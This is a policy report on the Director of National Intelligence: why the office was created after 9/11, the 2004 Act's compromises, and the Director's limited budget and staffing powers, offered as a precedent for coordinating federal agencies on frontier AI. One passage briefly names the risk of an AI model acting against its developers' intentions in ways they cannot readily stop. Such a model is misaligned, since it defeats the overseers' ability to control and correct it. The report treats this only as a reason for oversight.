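# The Director of National Intelligence as a Precedent for Coordinating Federal Agencies on AI Risk

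## What problem was the Director of National Intelligence meant to solve?

The Director of National Intelligence heads the United States intelligence community, the federal organisations that collect and analyse secret information for the president, the armed forces and the rest of the government. Congress created the post in December 2004, three years after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, and the first Director took office in 2005. The Director does not command most of the community, because nearly all of its agencies belong to cabinet departments whose secretaries kept their authority over them.

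The Director of National Intelligence replaced the Director of Central Intelligence, who from 1947 to 2005 ran the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and, on paper, led all the other intelligence agencies too. Investigators who looked into the 2001 attacks concluded that having the CIA's director lead the other agencies had hardly worked.

### Who owns the agencies

The intelligence community has 18 members. *Intelligence Community*, a web page of the Director's staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), shows where they belong in the government, as follows.

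| Home | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Independent | ODNI; CIA |
| Defense | National Security Agency (NSA); National Reconnaissance Office; National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency; Defense Intelligence Agency; intelligence branches of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force |
| Justice | Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI); an office of the Drug Enforcement Administration |
| Homeland Security | Office of Intelligence and Analysis; Coast Guard Intelligence |
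| State, Treasury, Energy | One office each |

The Congressional Research Service (2024) calls this a "federated community". Agencies in a federation share a task but keep their own chiefs, laws and budgets. The FBI and the NSA both look for terrorists, for example, but the FBI answers to the attorney general and the NSA to the secretary of defense, and different statutes limit what each may do.

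In this report, line authority is the power to give an organisation orders, set its budget, and hire, promote and dismiss its people. The head of the CIA has line authority over the CIA. A coordinator is an official whose job is to make several organisations work together, but who has no line authority over them. For example, a coordinator might be allowed to tell the NSA which foreign groups matter most this year, but not to move its linguists or replace its chief.

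Defense Department agencies accounted for about 80 percent of all US intelligence spending, according to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. The Commission was the independent, bipartisan body that Congress set up in 2002 to investigate the attacks. *The Performance of the Intelligence Community*, by the Commission's staff, gives two reasons for the Defense Department's large share. First, collecting intelligence costs far more than analysing it, because much of the collection depends on hardware in space, and Defense agencies ran most of the hardware. The National Reconnaissance Office buys and operates the satellites, the NSA intercepts communications and breaks codes, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency turns images into maps and analysis. Second, the armed forces had large intelligence organisations of their own to support commanders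 in the field.

The Defense Department's ownership of the satellite agencies affected what the satellites looked at. Precision-guided weapons need exact locations, and after the 1991 Gulf War the military came to depend on the national agencies for them. *Intelligence Community Reorganization*, a report for Congress (Best 2004), relays a suggestion that the United States had no warning of India's nuclear tests in May 1998 because its satellites were mainly serving forces in the Persian Gulf. Whether or not that explains the missed warning, the president's advisers and military commanders wanted different things from the same few satellites, and the agencies that ran them worked for the commanders' department.

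### The arrangement of 1947

The main purpose of the National Security Act of 1947 was to bring the armed services under one secretary of defense. Laurie West Van Hook, a historian on ODNI's staff, describes its intelligence provisions as a compromise that put off the hard questions. Congress wrote into law the post of Director of Central Intelligence, which President Truman had created the year before. It gave the director a right to inspect the intelligence that other parts of government produced, but no command over them. Lawmakers who had just fought fascism were wary of any single chief of secret services. They denied the CIA police powers and left internal security with the FBI, which had lobbied for it.

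By the 1990s the Director of Central Intelligence had three jobs: running the CIA, advising the president as the government's chief analyst, and managing the intelligence community. The 9/11 Commission wrote in *How to Do It?*, its report's chapter on reorganisation, that no recent director had done all three effectively and that management of the community usually suffered.

The Director of Central Intelligence had limited control over the intelligence agencies' money and staff. He combined the agencies' budget requests into a single programme and sent it to the president and Congress. To keep intelligence spending secret, Congress hid most of it in the Defense appropriation. The secretary of defense passed the CIA's share to the Director of Central Intelligence but paid the NSA and the two satellite and imagery agencies directly, while the FBI's money went to the attorney general. The Director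 of Central Intelligence could move funds from one programme to another only if the White House budget office and the head of the affected agency agreed. He needed the same agreement to move staff, and could move them for a year at most.

The Director of Central Intelligence had just as little control over appointments. Best explains that a secretary of defense who wanted a new chief for the NSA had to ask for the director's agreement, but could recommend the candidate to the president without it as long as the recommendation noted the disagreement. The director could not dismiss that chief afterwards, or set common standards for staff or computer systems across the agencies. The agencies also defined their spending differently, so George Tenet, who was director from 1997 to 2004, had trouble working out the intelligence community's total spending on counterterrorism.

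The 9/11 Commission warned that the Director of Central Intelligence's presentation of the joint budget gave a "false impression" of line authority. It judged that his real influence depended on his closeness to the president and his relations with others, above all the secretary of defense.

These problems were already known in 2001. Van Hook counts about twenty official studies of the intelligence community between 1947 and 2004. One of them, in 1971, called for a "director of national intelligence". In 1996 Congress made a smaller change, giving the Director of Central Intelligence extra deputies to manage the community, but they too had little authority.

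### A declaration of war that few people received

In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa. On 4 December Tenet wrote in a memorandum, "We are at war. I want no resources or people spared in this effort". He added that he meant both the CIA and the wider intelligence community.

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) traces what happened to Tenet's memo. He had addressed it only to CIA officials and to Joan Dempsey, his deputy for managing the community. Dempsey took out the passages on covert action and faxed the rest to the heads of the main agencies. Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, the head of the NSA, thought the memo was about the CIA, since no one had told him of anything the NSA was doing badly. CIA officials thought it was about the other agencies, since they believed they were already doing all they could. Almost everyone the Commission's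 staff interviewed years later had never seen the memo or had heard of it only after the attacks. The Commission commented that a Director of Central Intelligence "has to direct agencies without controlling them".

Tenet did not accept that he had failed to lead the intelligence community. In April 2004 he testified, in a passage printed in the Los Angeles Times' *'We Made Mistakes'*, that there had been an integrated plan against al-Qaeda from 1999, called "The Plan", which drew on every method of collection. The CIA's inspector general had praised one of Tenet's assistants, Charles Allen, for getting several agencies to collect more on Bin Ladin between 1998 and 2001. In the CIA's *Response to Inspector General's 9/11 Accountability Final Draft Report*, Tenet replied that Allen had been acting on his orders.

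He has a point about Allen, whose work with military officers in 2000 helped put the first Predator drone over Afghanistan that September. A coordinator with energy and White House backing could get things done. But the Commission's staff found that The Plan was essentially a plan for the CIA, and that no strategy tied together the human sources, intercepts, images and open publications that different agencies were gathering. The memo is weaker evidence than it looks, because it went to the wrong people and gave none of them a task, so it would probably have failed even in an organisation with a perfectly clear chain of command.

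### Two men who landed in Los Angeles

The case of Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two of the hijackers, is more instructive. The 9/11 Commission reconstructed it almost day by day.

In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications linked to men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Officials correctly suspected that the men were planning something, but had only their first names. The NSA's own database held enough information to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al Hazmi, but nobody looked, because the NSA saw itself as a service for other agencies and waited for one of them to ask. With his full name, officials could have checked State Department records, which showed that Hazmi had a US visa, issued in Jeddah at almost the same time as Khalid al Mihdhar's.

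The CIA meanwhile followed Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000 and learned that he had an American visa, but it did not put him on a watchlist or tell the FBI. The men flew on to Bangkok, where the warning arrived too late, and they disappeared into the city. On 14 January the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking them, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone was. The next day Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles. No one had asked the immigration service or the FBI to look out for them. In March a cable from Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not notice the cable's significance, and the Commission found no sign that the FBI ever received it.

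By August 2001 the FBI was looking for both men, without much urgency. Its acting director first heard of the search on 11 September.

James Pavitt, the head of the CIA's clandestine operations, told the Commission that everyone involved was responsible for managing the case. The head of the al-Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct what others did. The Commission thought a watchlist entry alone would probably not have stopped the attacks, because the two hijackers in this case were not pilots and al-Qaeda had coped when other recruits could not get into the country. Letting the two men in and following them might have revealed more, if the FBI had been patient enough.

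### What the Commission concluded, and where its case is weaker

The Commission thought failures to share information were a symptom of a deeper problem. In each of its examples, no one was responsible for drawing intelligence from anywhere in the government, assigning tasks across agencies and checking that they were done. It compared the agencies to specialists in a hospital, each ordering tests and prescribing drugs, with no attending physician in charge of the patient.

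The 9/11 Commission distinguished cooperation from joint action. When agencies cooperate, one of them defines the problem and asks the others for help. When they act jointly, people from all of them define it together from the start. The CIA and the FBI sometimes cooperated, but cooperation depends on somebody knowing what to ask for, and in January 2000 nobody at the CIA knew what was in the NSA's database.

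Incentives made this worse, because officials risked punishment for sharing a secret too widely but not for sharing it too little. The Commission also held that the intelligence community's nominal leader was answerable for its results but lacked the three powers any chief executive needs: control of the money, the ability to hire and fire senior managers, and the ability to set common standards.

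That is a strong case, but command alone would not have fixed every failure in it. The Commission lists ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot. Six were lapses by the CIA alone, the one agency over which the Director of Central Intelligence had full line authority, and two were lapses by the FBI alone. Information failed to reach people who needed it within agencies as well as between them. Tenet knew about the FBI's investigation of Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist taking flying lessons, weeks before the FBI's head of counterterrorism did.

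Investigators also did not settle whether the Director of Central Intelligence lacked power or failed to use it. A joint inquiry by the two congressional intelligence committees called him "either unable or unwilling" to enforce priorities across the community, and the Commission said that he often left unused even the authority he had. The distinction matters for the remedy because new powers help only an official who would use them. The agencies had also shown that they could work together without a change in the law. In the last weeks of 1999, when they feared attacks at the millennium, they shared information freely, and even the FBI took part, but this stopped once the danger seemed to have passed.

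### Iraq

A second, different kind of failure also pushed Congress towards reform. In October 2002 the intelligence community issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded the following March. A search team of 1,400 people reported in October 2003 that it had found signs of weapons-related work but no weapons. Its leader, David Kay, resigned in January 2004, saying he did not believe the stockpiles existed.

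This was mainly a failure of analysis, though poor sharing played some part. The agencies had pooled their judgements in one document, and most of them had drawn overconfident conclusions from thin evidence. Getting agencies to exchange what they know does not make their conclusions correct, and a coordinator who presses them to agree could make a shared mistake harder to spot. Van Hook writes that supporters of the 2004 law nonetheless offered it as the answer to both failures.

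### Why the question comes up again with AI

The Commission wanted a national director with real control over budgets and a say in choosing the agencies' chiefs, but Congress granted weaker powers. Former officials who helped build the office described it in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* in 2024 as having broad responsibilities but limited and ambiguous powers. The office therefore provides two decades of evidence about how much an official can do in that position.

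Federal work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now faces a similar problem. The danger may come from people who misuse a model, or from a model that acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Several departments and agencies each handle part of the work, from testing models to defending networks, and none has authority over the others.

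On 4 October 2026, President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal agencies on AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026), Clayton leads the new task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. The next day, the News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have. Can a coordinator get independent agencies to act together without the authority to command them? If the answer for intelligence is "partly", how much of that holds for AI?

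## Why did Congress create a coordinator and not a commander?

In the summer of 2004 the heads of three intelligence agencies, including the NSA, proposed putting their agencies under a single chief with full control of budgets and staff. Nobody in the White House answered them, and Congress never voted on the idea. The Senate and the House each passed a bill that left the NSA and the satellite agencies under the secretary of defense. The two chambers then spent most of the autumn arguing over how much of those agencies' money the new director would control.

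### What the Commission asked for

The 9/11 Commission's report, published on 22 July 2004, proposed a Senate-confirmed National Intelligence Director in the Executive Office of the President, with a staff of several hundred. Congress would stop hiding intelligence money in the Defense appropriation and pass a separate one, which the director would receive and divide among the agencies. The director could move funds between agencies when priorities changed, and would also approve the nominees to head the CIA, the NSA and the other main agencies and submit their names to the president.

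The 9/11 Commission proposed a strong director, but not one who would command the agencies. The agencies would mostly have stayed in their departments, and the Defense Department would have kept its own military intelligence programmes. The Commission had in mind someone like the chief executive of a large company, who controls the money and the senior appointments but leaves operations to the divisions. It conceded that a director with no agency of his own might have a weaker base of support.

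In May 2001 President George W. Bush ordered a review of the intelligence community, and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, led an outside panel that carried out part of it. The panel criticized the balance between military and national intelligence. It wanted to separate the job of leading the community from the job of running the CIA, and to give the community's leader more power. Van Hook dates the panel's final report to February 2002 and writes that Tenet read it but never "officially" received it. But Hadley, Allen and McLaughlin (2024), in *Intelligence Reform*, recall only a working paper.

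### The rival designs

John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president, endorsed all the Commission's recommendations on the day they came out, and reform became an election issue. The same day, the Senate's leaders gave the legislation to the Governmental Affairs Committee under Susan Collins, a Republican, and Joseph Lieberman, its senior Democrat, because they expected the intelligence and armed services committees to fight each other over it.

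Bush endorsed a national director on 2 August, but said the director would "oversee and coordinate" the agencies' work. John McLaughlin, the acting Director of Central Intelligence, learned of the announcement minutes before Bush made it. Reporters asked about the director's powers, and McLaughlin thought the president was not ready to commit to much more than coordination. The Washington Times (2004) called the question of powers the most politically explosive part of the Commission's plan.

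The three agency heads with the stronger proposal were McLaughlin, Michael Hayden of the NSA and James Clapper of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They thought the worst outcome would be a new director too weak to manage the intelligence community. Their view carries some weight because Hayden and Clapper had spent their careers in the military and ran two of the agencies that the Pentagon said it needed to keep.

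Senators Pat Roberts and John Rockefeller, the senior Republican and Democrat on the intelligence committee, also had bold plans. Roberts's plan would have split the CIA into three bodies, one each for analysis, clandestine operations, and science and technology.

| Design | The director and the money | The NSA and the satellite agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission | Receives and distributes a separate intelligence appropriation | Mostly stay in their departments; director submits nominees to lead them |
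| Roberts | More centralised authority | Leave the Defense Department for the new intelligence chief |
| Rockefeller | One budget under the director | Director controls their budgets, tasks and staff, except in wartime |
| Collins–Lieberman (Senate bill) | Full authority over the national intelligence budget | Stay in the secretary of defense's chain of command |
| House bill | Secretary of defense stays between the director and the Defense agencies | Stay under the secretary |

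White House staff drafted a bill of their own in early September. They seriously considered moving the NSA, the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency out of the Defense Department. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld objected, and the final draft kept the agencies in the department. The staff also wrote a passage on "preservation of authorities", meant to protect the chain of command between cabinet secretaries and the intelligence agencies in their departments. The most disputed clause of the eventual law came from that passage.

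The Senate passed the Collins–Lieberman bill on 6 October by 96 votes to 2. The House passed its own bill two days later by 282 to 134. Republican leaders had written the House bill without Democratic support and filled it with immigration and law-enforcement measures, which some observers saw as bargaining chips.

On 18 October the national security adviser and the budget director told the negotiators that President Bush preferred the Senate's stronger budget powers and also wanted the passage preserving the secretaries' authority. Each side in Congress could therefore claim that he agreed with it.

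### The Pentagon's case

The Defense Department had a serious argument. After the 1991 Gulf War, the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, told senators that the national agencies had not supported him well enough. John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, recalled this at an August 2004 hearing and said the department and the agencies had worked ever since to build the support that troops in Afghanistan and Iraq now had (U.S. Department of Defense, *Hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee on U.S. Intelligence*, 2004). By 2004 the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took part in military operations from the planning stage onwards, as an official explained in a Defense Department memorandum on the reform. Commanders had come to rely on these agencies much as they relied on their own units.

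Suppose the secretary of defense runs the NSA's operations while a national director controls its budget. The NSA's head then has two superiors. The secretary tells him to support a division in Iraq, but the director, who may care more about North Korea, decides whether the NSA can pay for the linguists and equipment. If they disagree, only the president can settle it, and soldiers in combat cannot wait for that. The secretary would have to answer for casualties he lacked the means to prevent. Control of the budget matters even when nobody disagrees about an operation, because satellites take years to build and today's purchases determine what commanders can see years later.

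Carl Levin, the senior Democrat on Warner's committee, shared this worry. He warned that confused or duplicated lines of command would leave the country less secure.

Rumsfeld told the 9/11 Commission in the spring that there might be ways to strengthen intelligence, but that centralising it was not one of them. At the August hearing he asked Congress to keep "clear lines of authority and responsibility" between the president, the heads of departments and the operational agencies. Lieutenant General Ronald Burgess, then the senior intelligence officer on the Joint Staff, writes in *From the Defense Department to Liberty Crossing* (2024) that Rumsfeld also thought the reform would cause confusion and duplication without much improving performance.

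Duncan Hunter, the California Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, did the most to win votes for the objection. In October he telephoned General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to ask his opinion of the budget proposals, and Myers and Burgess wrote him a letter. Myers argued that the secretary should be responsible for the agencies that support combat, "including budget preparation and execution". According to Government Executive's *Pentagon renews fight for control over defense intelligence budgets* (2004), his reasoning was that the agencies should submit their budget requests through the secretary so that the requests took account of what forces in the field needed, and that the money from Congress should reach the agencies the same way.

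Hunter published the letter. Many readers took it to mean that a stronger director would hurt American troops in wartime. Myers, the country's most senior military officer, now seemed to oppose the president's stated preference weeks before an election. Burgess recalls Myers telling him that someone at the White House had called to say Myers had just lost Bush a second term. Myers thought he had no choice, because the law required him to give Congress his honest advice when it asked.

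His argument is much stronger against Roberts's plan than against the Senate bill. Collins and Lieberman had left the agencies in the defense secretary's chain of command, so an order from the field would have travelled as before. Colin Powell, the secretary of state and a former general, testified that their bill would give the troops better intelligence. The Pentagon was also describing only one side of the problem. If the satellites really missed India's nuclear tests because they were serving forces in the Persian Gulf, then military control also had drawbacks for everyone else who needed the satellites.

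Others objected to any reorganisation during a war. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, compared it in a White House meeting to performing "surgery while galloping on a horse". The 9/11 Commission replied that the United States had created the Joint Chiefs of Staff and built the Pentagon in wartime. The objection about having two bosses is harder to answer, and the problem remained because the final law still divided the agencies between the director and the secretary.

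### How four words broke the deadlock

A conference committee of members from both chambers had to merge the two bills, but it made no progress before the election. Thomas Kean, the 9/11 Commission's chairman, said that a weakened director would be worse than none. Bush called the Republican leaders on 24 October to ask for a bill, with little effect.

After winning re-election on 2 November, Bush made intelligence reform his first priority, and the senators and House Republicans began to make concessions. The senators gave up on publishing the total intelligence budget. They also accepted a cap on how much money the director could move between agencies, though they had wanted no cap. House Republicans agreed to let the director oversee the budget as long as the departments kept control of day-to-day spending.

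The four lead negotiators reached an agreement early on Saturday 20 November. That afternoon the House left for Thanksgiving without voting on it, because Hunter and another committee chairman, James Sensenbrenner, objected. Sensenbrenner wanted the immigration measures restored, and Hunter was still unhappy about the chain of command. The next day Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained on television that Hunter had already accepted wording on the chain of command that the vice president's lawyer had drafted.

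By December the only remaining dispute was over the passage on preserving the secretaries' authority. Over the weekend of 4 and 5 December, congressional and White House staff searched a thesaurus for a word that would give the director neither too much power nor too little. According to Collins's account in the CIA's journal, Studies in Intelligence, her lawyer suggested that the director should "respect and not abrogate" the secretary's authority. She sent the phrase to Lieberman, who agreed. Vice President Dick Cheney took it to Hunter, who also accepted, and they had a deal by the end of Sunday night.

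The House approved the bill on 7 December by 336 votes to 75, and the Senate the next day by 89 to 2. Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act (the 2004 Act) on 17 December. The Congressional Research Service (2004) said the agreed text gave the director substantial authority over intelligence budgets "but not operational control".

### Two ways to read the clause

The compromise, which this report calls the non-abrogation clause, became section 1018 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act* (2004). In it, Congress told the president to issue guidelines for implementing the Director's powers in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" the responsibilities that other laws give to department heads.

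Hunter's objection concerned only the Defense Department, but the clause also covers State, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, the Treasury and the White House budget office. Several of the laws it lists are general ones that put a secretary in charge of a department, and almost any decision about an agency's money or staff involves that kind of responsibility.

Collins reads the clause narrowly. She wrote that the four words did not reduce the Director's power and only made clear that Congress was not changing the military chain of command. The text gives her reading some support. To abrogate a responsibility is to abolish it, which goes well beyond interfering with it, and the same sentence calls for "effective implementation" of the Director's powers.

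Burgess reads the clause broadly, to mean in effect that nothing in the Act may affect the secretary of defense's statutory responsibilities. "Respects" is vaguer than "abrogate", so a department's lawyers can interpret it more broadly.

Suppose the Director wants to move ten NSA linguists to a counterterrorism centre for a year. Section 1018 is no obstacle on Collins's reading, because the secretary of defense still runs the NSA without them. Burgess's reading lets the secretary reply that managing the department's staff is his job by law and that the Director is taking part of it away. Even if the secretary's lawyers are wrong, arguing over it takes time. Hayden and two former Directors, writing in the same issue of Studies in Intelligence, said that department heads could stall transfers and other decisions by objecting to them under the clause.

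The president's guidelines should have settled which reading was right. Seven years after the Act, the Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* (2011) reported that no president had issued any, although Bush had revised a general order on intelligence in 2008, partly to clarify the Director's powers. One explanation was that no Director had used these powers in a way that made a department ask for guidelines.

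### The price of a deadline

The Act probably would not have passed without the 9/11 attacks, the 9/11 Commission's report and the 2004 election. The Commission thought earlier attempts at reform had failed because presidents did not support them, the Director of Central Intelligence or the secretary of defense opposed them, or some of the ideas were poor. In July 2004 Tenet, who opposed splitting his job in two, had just left office, and both presidential candidates needed a position on reform. When senators complained that Congress was moving too fast, Collins showed them a poster listing half a century of studies on the subject.

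The complaint was still fair. Warner pointed out that Congress had not rushed the National Security Act of 1947 or the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganised the military. Bush had appointed a separate commission to study the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, and Congress passed the 2004 Act before that commission reported. Few of the officials at the White House meetings on reform had ever done intelligence work. McLaughlin told colleagues he felt like a patient on an operating table, surrounded by people who had never been to medical school.

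Most of the ambiguity came from disagreement rather than haste. The negotiators knew exactly what they disagreed about, and the heads of intelligence and the secretaries of defense had been at odds over money for almost sixty years. Six more months would hardly have changed Hunter's mind or Collins's. The deadline mattered because it strengthened Hunter, who was willing to let the bill die. Congress was about to adjourn, and Collins needed his support to get the speaker to schedule a vote. She refused to severely weaken the director to win him over, so they settled on wording that each could accept. Rockefeller said in 2008 that the two chambers had left some points ambiguous or unresolved because the talks would otherwise have collapsed.

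Members of Congress disagreed about what they had passed. Lieberman promised that someone would at last be responsible, while Roberts saw only "marginally improved budget authorities". In 2008 Warner told Michael McConnell, the second Director, that he lacked the line authority "that we somehow felt that we were intending to give you", and McConnell agreed that he did not have it. But in August 2004 Warner had suggested that the director and the secretary of defense work as partners and present budgets jointly.

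John Lehman, a member of the 9/11 Commission, argued in 2004 that Congress could fix any mistakes within a few years, as it had when it amended the 1947 law in 1949. In 2010 Congress gave the Director some more management powers, but not command of the agencies. Stephen Hadley and Michael Allen, who both served on Bush's National Security Council staff, wrote in 2024 that a new attempt to give the Director full control of money and staff would meet the same resistance. They thought it unlikely to succeed without another major crisis or intelligence failure.

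## What can the Director do with the agencies' money and people?

The Director of National Intelligence has budget power, although people often say otherwise. Congress refused to give the Director full control of the agencies' money, but the Director decides what to request in the main intelligence budget each year, and the White House budget office releases the money on the Director's instructions. These powers are weaker once the year has begun, when the Director can move only small sums between agencies against a department's wishes. The Director also has less influence over the FBI's budget than over the NSA's, and cannot dismiss the head of any agency.

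The United States has two intelligence budgets. The National Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that serves the whole government, while the Military Intelligence Program pays for tactical intelligence that only the armed forces need. Congress appropriated $76.5 billion for the national program and $29.8 billion for the military one in fiscal year 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

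### One dollar, from request to spending

If the NSA wants money to help pay a linguist, section 3024 of title 50 of the U.S. Code sets out most of the steps from the initial idea to the salary payment.

Budget work begins about two years before the NSA can spend the money. The president sets intelligence priorities, and within them the Director decides what guidance to give the agencies and the secretaries of their departments. If China comes first in that guidance, the NSA has a reason to ask for Chinese linguists.

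The NSA and the Defense Department then submit their proposals, and the Director combines them with everyone else's into a single budget. This is the Director's strongest power over money. Under the 2004 Act, the Director shall "develop and determine" the budget, whereas the old Director of Central Intelligence could only "facilitate" its development. Caryn Wagner, the national programme's first chief financial officer, explains in *Managing IC Resources Before and After IRTPA* (2024) that the new wording made the Director the final decision-maker. She recalls that before the reform the Defense Department usually accepted the Director of Central Intelligence's decisions about its agencies, but some disputes, often over expensive satellites, went to the White House.

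Section 3024 does not limit how much the Director can change at this stage. The Director can remove the linguist's dollar, or move a billion dollars from one Defense agency's plan to another's.

The Director next presents the budget to the president, along with any comments from the secretaries. At this stage the Director only advises, and the president decides what goes to Congress. A secretary of defense who has lost an argument with the Director can make it again to the president.

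The Director can explain and defend the budget request to Congress but has no vote on it. The intelligence committees authorise amounts for each activity in a classified schedule, and the appropriations committees provide the money, most of it in the annual defense bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its latest bill, gives a single total of nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence community. Agencies in other departments get their money from other subcommittees.

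After Congress appropriates money, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, must apportion it, which means releasing it to the department for a stated period or purpose. The 2004 Act requires OMB to do this "at the exclusive direction" of the Director. Before the Act, the intelligence chief's authority over the money had in effect ended when the budget request was finished. John Schuhart, a budget official on the staff of the Director of Central Intelligence, suggested the change as a way to get some of the benefits of a separate intelligence appropriation without creating one.

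The Director can set conditions on money that Congress has already approved. Wagner's staff did this by having OMB add footnotes to the apportionment documents. A footnote might hold back NSA money until the agency produces a hiring plan. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 review of the Director's powers went further, saying the Director could withhold funds from an agency that ignored his spending priorities. However, section 3024 makes apportionment subject to the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which limits when the executive branch can refuse to spend what Congress has appropriated. The Director can delay or steer the money but cannot cancel it alone, and Wagner gives no example of a Director cutting off an agency's funds.

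Finally, the dollar passes through the Defense Department to the NSA, which hires the linguist. At this stage the Director mostly monitors the spending, and since 2022 Congress has required that monitoring to include audits and evaluations. If a department's comptroller, its chief financial official, disregards the Director's instructions, the Director has 15 days to report it to the president and Congress.

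The Congressional Research Service wrote that the Director's influence on Defense intelligence spending was generally seen as greater than that of the old Director of Central Intelligence, but "not necessarily different in kind". That seems fair for the period before the budget request goes to Congress, because the old director already had a good deal of influence over the Defense agencies' plans at that stage. But it understates the importance of the power over apportionment, which the old director did not have.

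### Why the FBI is harder to fund than the NSA

Most of the national programme's money is in the Defense Department. If the Director gives the NSA more and the National Reconnaissance Office less, the money stays inside that department, under one part of OMB and one pair of congressional subcommittees. The FBI belongs to the Justice Department, so giving it more usually means taking money out of Defense.

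Wagner explains why this is so difficult. OMB divides its budget work among five offices, each with its own spending total, and the national programme has money in three of them. Moving a dollar from the NSA to the FBI requires one office to lower its total and another to raise its own. Until 2021, and again for 2024 and 2025, Congress also capped defense and non-defense spending separately, so even if both offices agreed, there might be no room for the dollar under the non-defense cap. The departments also budget on different schedules. Defense plans five years ahead, while the others plan one year at a time and finish earlier.

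During Wagner's time, the Director's staff once got money shifted, in theory, from Defense to an intelligence project at the FBI. When the final figures came out, the project had its increase but the FBI's total had not changed, so the FBI had to pay for the project by cutting its law-enforcement work. The Director's staff had not intended this, and it made them unpopular at the FBI.

James Clapper, who became Director in 2010, found a partial remedy. He signed a memorandum with OMB and the FBI guaranteeing that he would see the FBI's budget before it became final. He also had the managers of each agency's programme, inside and outside Defense, brief him on how they had followed his guidance, early enough for him to raise problems with the department or OMB. These arrangements let him object, but did not give him control of the FBI's money.

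The Director's budget power is therefore weakest where the 2001 attacks had shown it was most needed. Congress wanted the Director to connect foreign intelligence with the work of the FBI and, later, Homeland Security, but the Director finds these agencies' budgets the hardest to change. Wagner thinks further progress without a new law would require sustained attention from a Director and strong support from the White House.

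### The separate military budget

The secretary of defense develops the Military Intelligence Program, and the Director only participates. This programme might pay for equipment that a brigade commander uses to see what is over the next hill, for example, while the national programme would pay for a satellite that the president's advisers also use. The Director gives guidance on the military programme, and the secretary must consult the Director before moving money within it but does not need the Director's agreement.

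On paper, the Director has much less authority over the military programme's money than over the FBI's intelligence money, which is in the national programme. Yet according to Wagner, several Directors have said they had more real authority over the military programme than over the parts of the national programme outside the Defense Department. One reason may be that they dealt with a single official, the under secretary of defense for intelligence, who runs the military programme and since 2007 has also been Director of Defense Intelligence in the national one. When Clapper was Director, he and the under secretary began issuing joint guidance for both budgets.

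### Moving money during the year

Agencies plan their budgets so far ahead that their needs change before they spend the money. If a war begins, the Director may want to pay for more work on it immediately with money that Congress gave another agency for something else.

No one may transfer money in the national programme, or change its purpose, without the Director's approval, except under procedures the Director has set. This rule would apply, for example, if the NSA wanted to spend money budgeted for linguists on computers.

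Taking money away from an agency is harder. The Director needs OMB's approval and must consult the head of the affected department, but no longer needs the department's consent for smaller sums. The money must go to a higher-priority intelligence activity. The move must also meet an emergent need, make a programme more effective or increase efficiency, and it may not end the purchase of a major system.

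The 2004 Act also limited how much money the Director can take. Without the department head's consent, the total taken from any department or agency in a fiscal year must be less than $150 million and less than 5 percent of its money in the national programme. Both limits are still in force. The amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*, which run through Public Law 119-99, list no change to either.

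The lower of the two limits applies, and which one that is depends on the size of the agency's budget:

- An agency with $1 billion can lose just under $50 million, because 5 percent of its budget is less than $150 million.
- At $3 billion the two limits are equal, since 5 percent of $3 billion is $150 million.
- An agency with $10 billion can still lose only $150 million, or 1.5 percent of its budget.

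Once an agency's budget exceeds $3 billion, the share the Director can take shrinks as the budget grows. The limit applies to the year's total, so if the Director takes $90 million from the $10 billion agency in January, less than $60 million remains for the rest of the year. Congress fixed the $150 million in law, so inflation has reduced its value since 2004.

The limit applies to "any department or agency, as appropriate", so it is unclear whether the NSA and the satellite agencies each have their own $150 million limit or share one for the whole Defense Department. If they share it, the Director could take less than $150 million a year from all of them together, or about 0.2 percent of a national programme the size of 2024's.

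A department head can waive both limits, and the ban on ending a major purchase, by agreeing to the transfer. The CIA belongs to no department, so its own director gives consent. Only the head or deputy head can consent, so a request to the Pentagon may be delayed until the secretary or deputy secretary of defense has time to consider it.

Congress can also tighten the rules in each year's appropriations acts, and the Director must send the committees a report explaining every proposed transfer that requires notice to them. Wagner recalls that under Clapper some Defense money did go to agencies in other departments during the year, until the defense appropriations subcommittees noticed and refused to support more such transfers. The subcommittees did not want money to leave the part of the budget they controlled.

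These limits make the annual budget request much more important than anything the Director can do later. A Director who forgets to include funding for something may have to wait for the next year's request.

### Moving people

The 2004 Act let the Director move staff in two ways, both with OMB's approval. The Director could send up to 100 people from the agencies to a new national intelligence centre during its first year. The Director could also transfer employees between agencies for up to two years, under procedures worked out with the departments.

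The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law in December 2025, repealed both powers, along with the Director's power to create new centres. The repeal appears under a heading about new centres, but it removed the whole subsection on transferring staff, including the general two-year power.

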